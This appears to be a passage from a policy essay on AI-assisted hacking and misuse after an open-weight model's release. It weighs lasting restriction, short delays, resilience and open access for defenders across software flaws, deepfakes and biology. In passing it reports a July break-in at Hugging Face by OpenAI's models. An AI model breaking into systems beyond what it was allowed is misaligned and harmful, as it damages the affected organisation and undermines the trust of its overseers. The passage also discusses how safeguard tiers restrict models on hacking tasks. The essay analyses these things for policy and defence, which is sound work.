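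The best known, PHP2Shell, was a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites. Its developers had to schedule emergency fixes after the details leaked (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Attackers then used the flaws against equipment made by the security company Palo Alto Networks (The Hacker News, *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces*, 2026). That company had early access to Mythos too. A firm can scan its own code thoroughly and still be attacked through a component that someone else wrote.

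GitLab, a system that many organisations use to store and manage their code, had two flaws of the highest possible severity in the same month. eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) warned customers that the fixes of 12 October did not cover the second flaw, which affected versions going back 12 years. The volunteers behind Alpine Linux updated their GitLab server, but this left a flaw open in Ruby, another piece of software the server relied on. They discovered this only after someone had tried to break in, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

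These attacks happened after GLM-5.3's weights came out, but the timing doesn't show that the model contributed to them. Skilled attackers have long been able to exploit a published flaw quickly without an open-weight model. A disclosed flaw also hasn't necessarily harmed anyone. Most of the October news was about flaws that researchers had found and developers were fixing, which is what the delay was supposed to give defenders time to do.

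VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or less than 1%. The count was also two in late September, when the total was 300. VulnCheck takes the low share as a sign that the flaws aren't much use to attackers. It could equally mean that defenders fixed them in time, since a defender found and reported each one. The figure doesn't cover flaws that attackers found with their own copy of GLM-5.3 and kept to themselves.

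Harm can also grow while the share of published flaws that attackers exploit stays steady. If the number of published flaws doubles and the share doesn't change, attackers exploit twice as many flaws. A count of exploited flaws also doesn't show how many victims each one had.

Some kinds of evidence take longer to appear than others. Attacks on a newly published flaw can show up within a day, as *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports of an earlier GitLab flaw in September. Working out how an attack was done takes longer. The malware signed with cracked 512-bit keys was probably in use by March 2010, and the analysis explaining it came out in 2011. Yearly crime figures for 2026 will appear in 2027, and the first census of deepfakes appeared about 18 months after FakeApp.

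Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no records with a developer, which makes their use of AI harder to prove. No catastrophe is known to have happened in the three months since GLM-5.3's release. That is good evidence against immediate chaos, which people would have noticed, but it is weak evidence about whether break-ins by amateurs are gradually rising.

### Lasting restriction or a short delay

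Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, want to keep the most dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists permanently. In Toner's summary of their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would lock down the weights of models that could be misused, and technical safeguards would stop the models from helping with attacks.

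The case that delay doesn't reduce harm starts from harms so severe that even one success is too many. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, some people will try, and a single attack could kill thousands or millions. On this view, because society can't yet reliably stop such attacks, a restriction that lapses after five months only postpones the catastrophe.

Toner accepts most of these premises but rejects the conclusion, because any given ability keeps getting cheaper. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become more invasive and less effective. For example, a Chinese company trained GLM-5.3 and gave it away, and no American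 rule about weights or safeguards could have stopped that.

A supporter of restriction can answer that slowing the spread is worthwhile even if stopping it is impossible. When Toner presses people who say they favour nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two. She has little objection to that, but disagrees with those who want the restriction to last indefinitely.

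Toner proposes treating the adaptation buffer, the time before an ability spreads, as a deadline for preparation. Governments could teach operators of power and water systems what is coming, pay for new defensive tools built on the best models, and plan how to recover from a large attack. She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open versions of their models, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous abilities, so that preparation can start earlier.

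The open-source figures from 2026 support the worry that the buffer will be too short. At the pace of that summer and autumn, at least two-thirds of reported flaws would still be open after five months, though fixing up to a third is better than fixing none. Toner concedes that some adaptations may be too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. In that case there would be no buffer. She claims only that preparing does more good than trying to hold on to control.

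Anderljung and Hazell take a middle position in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. They divide measures into those that limit access to an ability, those that block misuse or reduce its harm, and those that punish offenders and help victims afterwards. They prefer the later kinds, which interfere less with legitimate use. They think limiting access is justified when the possible harm is very large, when the other measures don't work well enough, or when a developer can restrict dangerous uses without affecting many other users.

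### Resilience first

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that extraordinary government restrictions, meaning those that act on predicted harm, burden people who did nothing wrong, or bypass the normal process of making law, do too much harm. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification. To keep dangerous models from spreading, a government would eventually have to license releases and restrict open weights, and it would face the same pressure with every new technology.

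They point to the encryption controls of the 1990s, when the US government criminally investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software. After the government relaxed these controls, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Programs that find software flaws automatically, far faster than any person, have also been free for years. Defenders adopted them widely and had an advantage because they had better access to their own systems.

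Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to prioritize resilience, the ability of a system to withstand an attack and recover from it. For hacking, this would include AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and rewards for people who report flaws in these institutions' software. If restriction can delay harmful uses by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for them. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could make the restriction ineffective, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

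They acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is bad at all three. This is the weakest point in their argument. A restriction needs only one decision, so an official who rejects one today in favour of resilience may get neither. They also grant that restricting access might help in the short run, which puts them closer to Toner than their language suggests.

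Encryption is only partly comparable to a model that writes exploits. Strong encryption protects its users and is of little use to most attackers, while a model that writes exploits directly helps both attackers and defenders. Early flaw-finding programs needed skilled operators, which limited who could misuse them, but GLM-5.3 did much of the expert work by itself in Epoch AI's test.

### Open models for defenders

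Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, argues that open-weight models equip defenders too. In early October 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more break-ins, but that it would have sped up existing trends rather than created a new kind of threat. People who warned about open-weight models had in effect predicted a noticeable change, but GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month with little public sign of one.

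After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) partly revised his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on the 30th. He still largely stood by his argument but was now nervous about it. He admitted that he should have defined "fine", because an expensive, difficult change in how the whole industry handles software might not seem fine to someone who hadn't expected it. He also gave more credit to the researchers who had predicted a period of instability but not disaster.

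He still thinks several things have to go right for an attacker before anyone is harmed. The Firefox attack, for example, works only on people who visit the attacker's page. He mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month but gives it little weight, because thieves were stealing from the cryptocurrency industry long before these models existed.

There is one good example of open models helping a defender. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the break-in by OpenAI's models in July, according to The Next Web. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that claim overstated.

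Critics of open release have a stronger argument than any single incident, which is that no one can recall published weights. If Lambert is wrong about the balance between attack and defence, releasing a model is a permanent mistake, whereas a developer who holds one back for three months and finds the danger small has deprived defenders of it only for those months.

### Whether restriction shut out defenders

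The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks those lost months matter a great deal. He wrote *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* in June 2026, when the US government's order had taken Mythos offline. Defenders could not use the best model, even though it ran on servers that Anthropic monitored for misuse around the clock. But attackers had just gained GLM-5.2, which they could run privately on eight data-centre chips.

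Until then, he argues, criminals who used a capable model had to accept that its developer kept records of their methods and targets. He expected a black market in access to private copies, like those for malware and stolen passwords. He proposes getting the best models to as many defenders as possible, and to the companies that build security products, even if some attackers also get access.

Suppose, in the calculation from the start of this section, that small organisations would have fixed half of their remaining flaws every three months with access to the closed model, but only every ten months without it. When the open-weight model arrives after five months, they have 71% of their flaws left instead of 31%. The restriction has then harmed them, unless attackers with access to the closed model would have done even more damage during those five months.

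Anthropic has answered part of the complaint. After a first expansion in June, it opened the programme on 6 October to many more defenders, including maintainers of open-source software and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. By then, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for five weeks, and many smaller defenders therefore got no benefit from the delay.

The new scheme also still withholds a lot from users in its lowest tier. In a test of 50 hacking tasks reported by The Hacker News, the safeguards for that tier blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 46. Approved testers in the next tier met no blocks, and the model completed 34 tasks. A defender who only wants to analyse malware may not need more than the lowest tier, but one who wants to test a hospital's network by attacking it has to apply for the higher tier as an organisation.

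Information was restricted as well as access. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, objected to contract terms that could keep Glasswing partners from warning others about urgent risks. If one partner finds a flaw in software that thousands of companies use, most of the benefit of the delay depends on warning those companies.

### Which harms a delay suits

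A short delay suits software that someone can patch and whose users install updates quickly. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that defenders of important software might have needed only a few weeks in 2026. That is plausible for a web browser with one owner and automatic updates. The open-source record suggests that projects maintained by a few volunteers need much longer, and a hospital scanner or a factory controller may go years without an update. Disconnecting such devices from the internet or replacing them would be more useful than waiting for a patch.

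Sexual deepfakes are at the other extreme, because photographs can't be patched against the tools that make them. A tool that arrives five months later works just as well on every portrait already online. The delay spares some people for five months, which is worthwhile, but it doesn't make later victims any safer.

A delay could allow time for platforms to learn to recognise fake images and block them from being shared, and for new laws to let courts punish the people who make them. But the first deepfake laws took years, so a delay of a few months would have ended long before they passed. Restricting a model of this kind makes sense if the developer can keep the restriction in place, as it can with a closed image generator, but not as a way to gain time.

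A short delay also helps little in biology, but for a different reason. Countermeasures take years. Leicht and Phillips-Robins mention vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new outbreaks, but note that perfect protection against pathogens is slow and expensive to build and nearly impossible to achieve. If a new vaccine takes five years, a five-month delay provides a twelfth of the time needed.

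Some biological defences are quicker. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and sequences, and governments can track dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan favour these because an attacker has to get through the laboratory steps wherever the instructions came from. To be useful in biology, a warning has to come years before the model it concerns. Toner thought, when she wrote her essay, that AI help for novices in making known pathogens was already foreseeable enough for work on these defences to begin.

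The same facts strengthen the case for a longer restriction. Biology meets Anderljung and Hazell's conditions more fully than a browser flaw does, because the possible harm is enormous and the alternatives to restriction are slow. A developer whose new model could seriously help a novice make a pathogen therefore has a good reason not to publish the weights at all, even if it would publish a model that is equally good at hacking after a few months.
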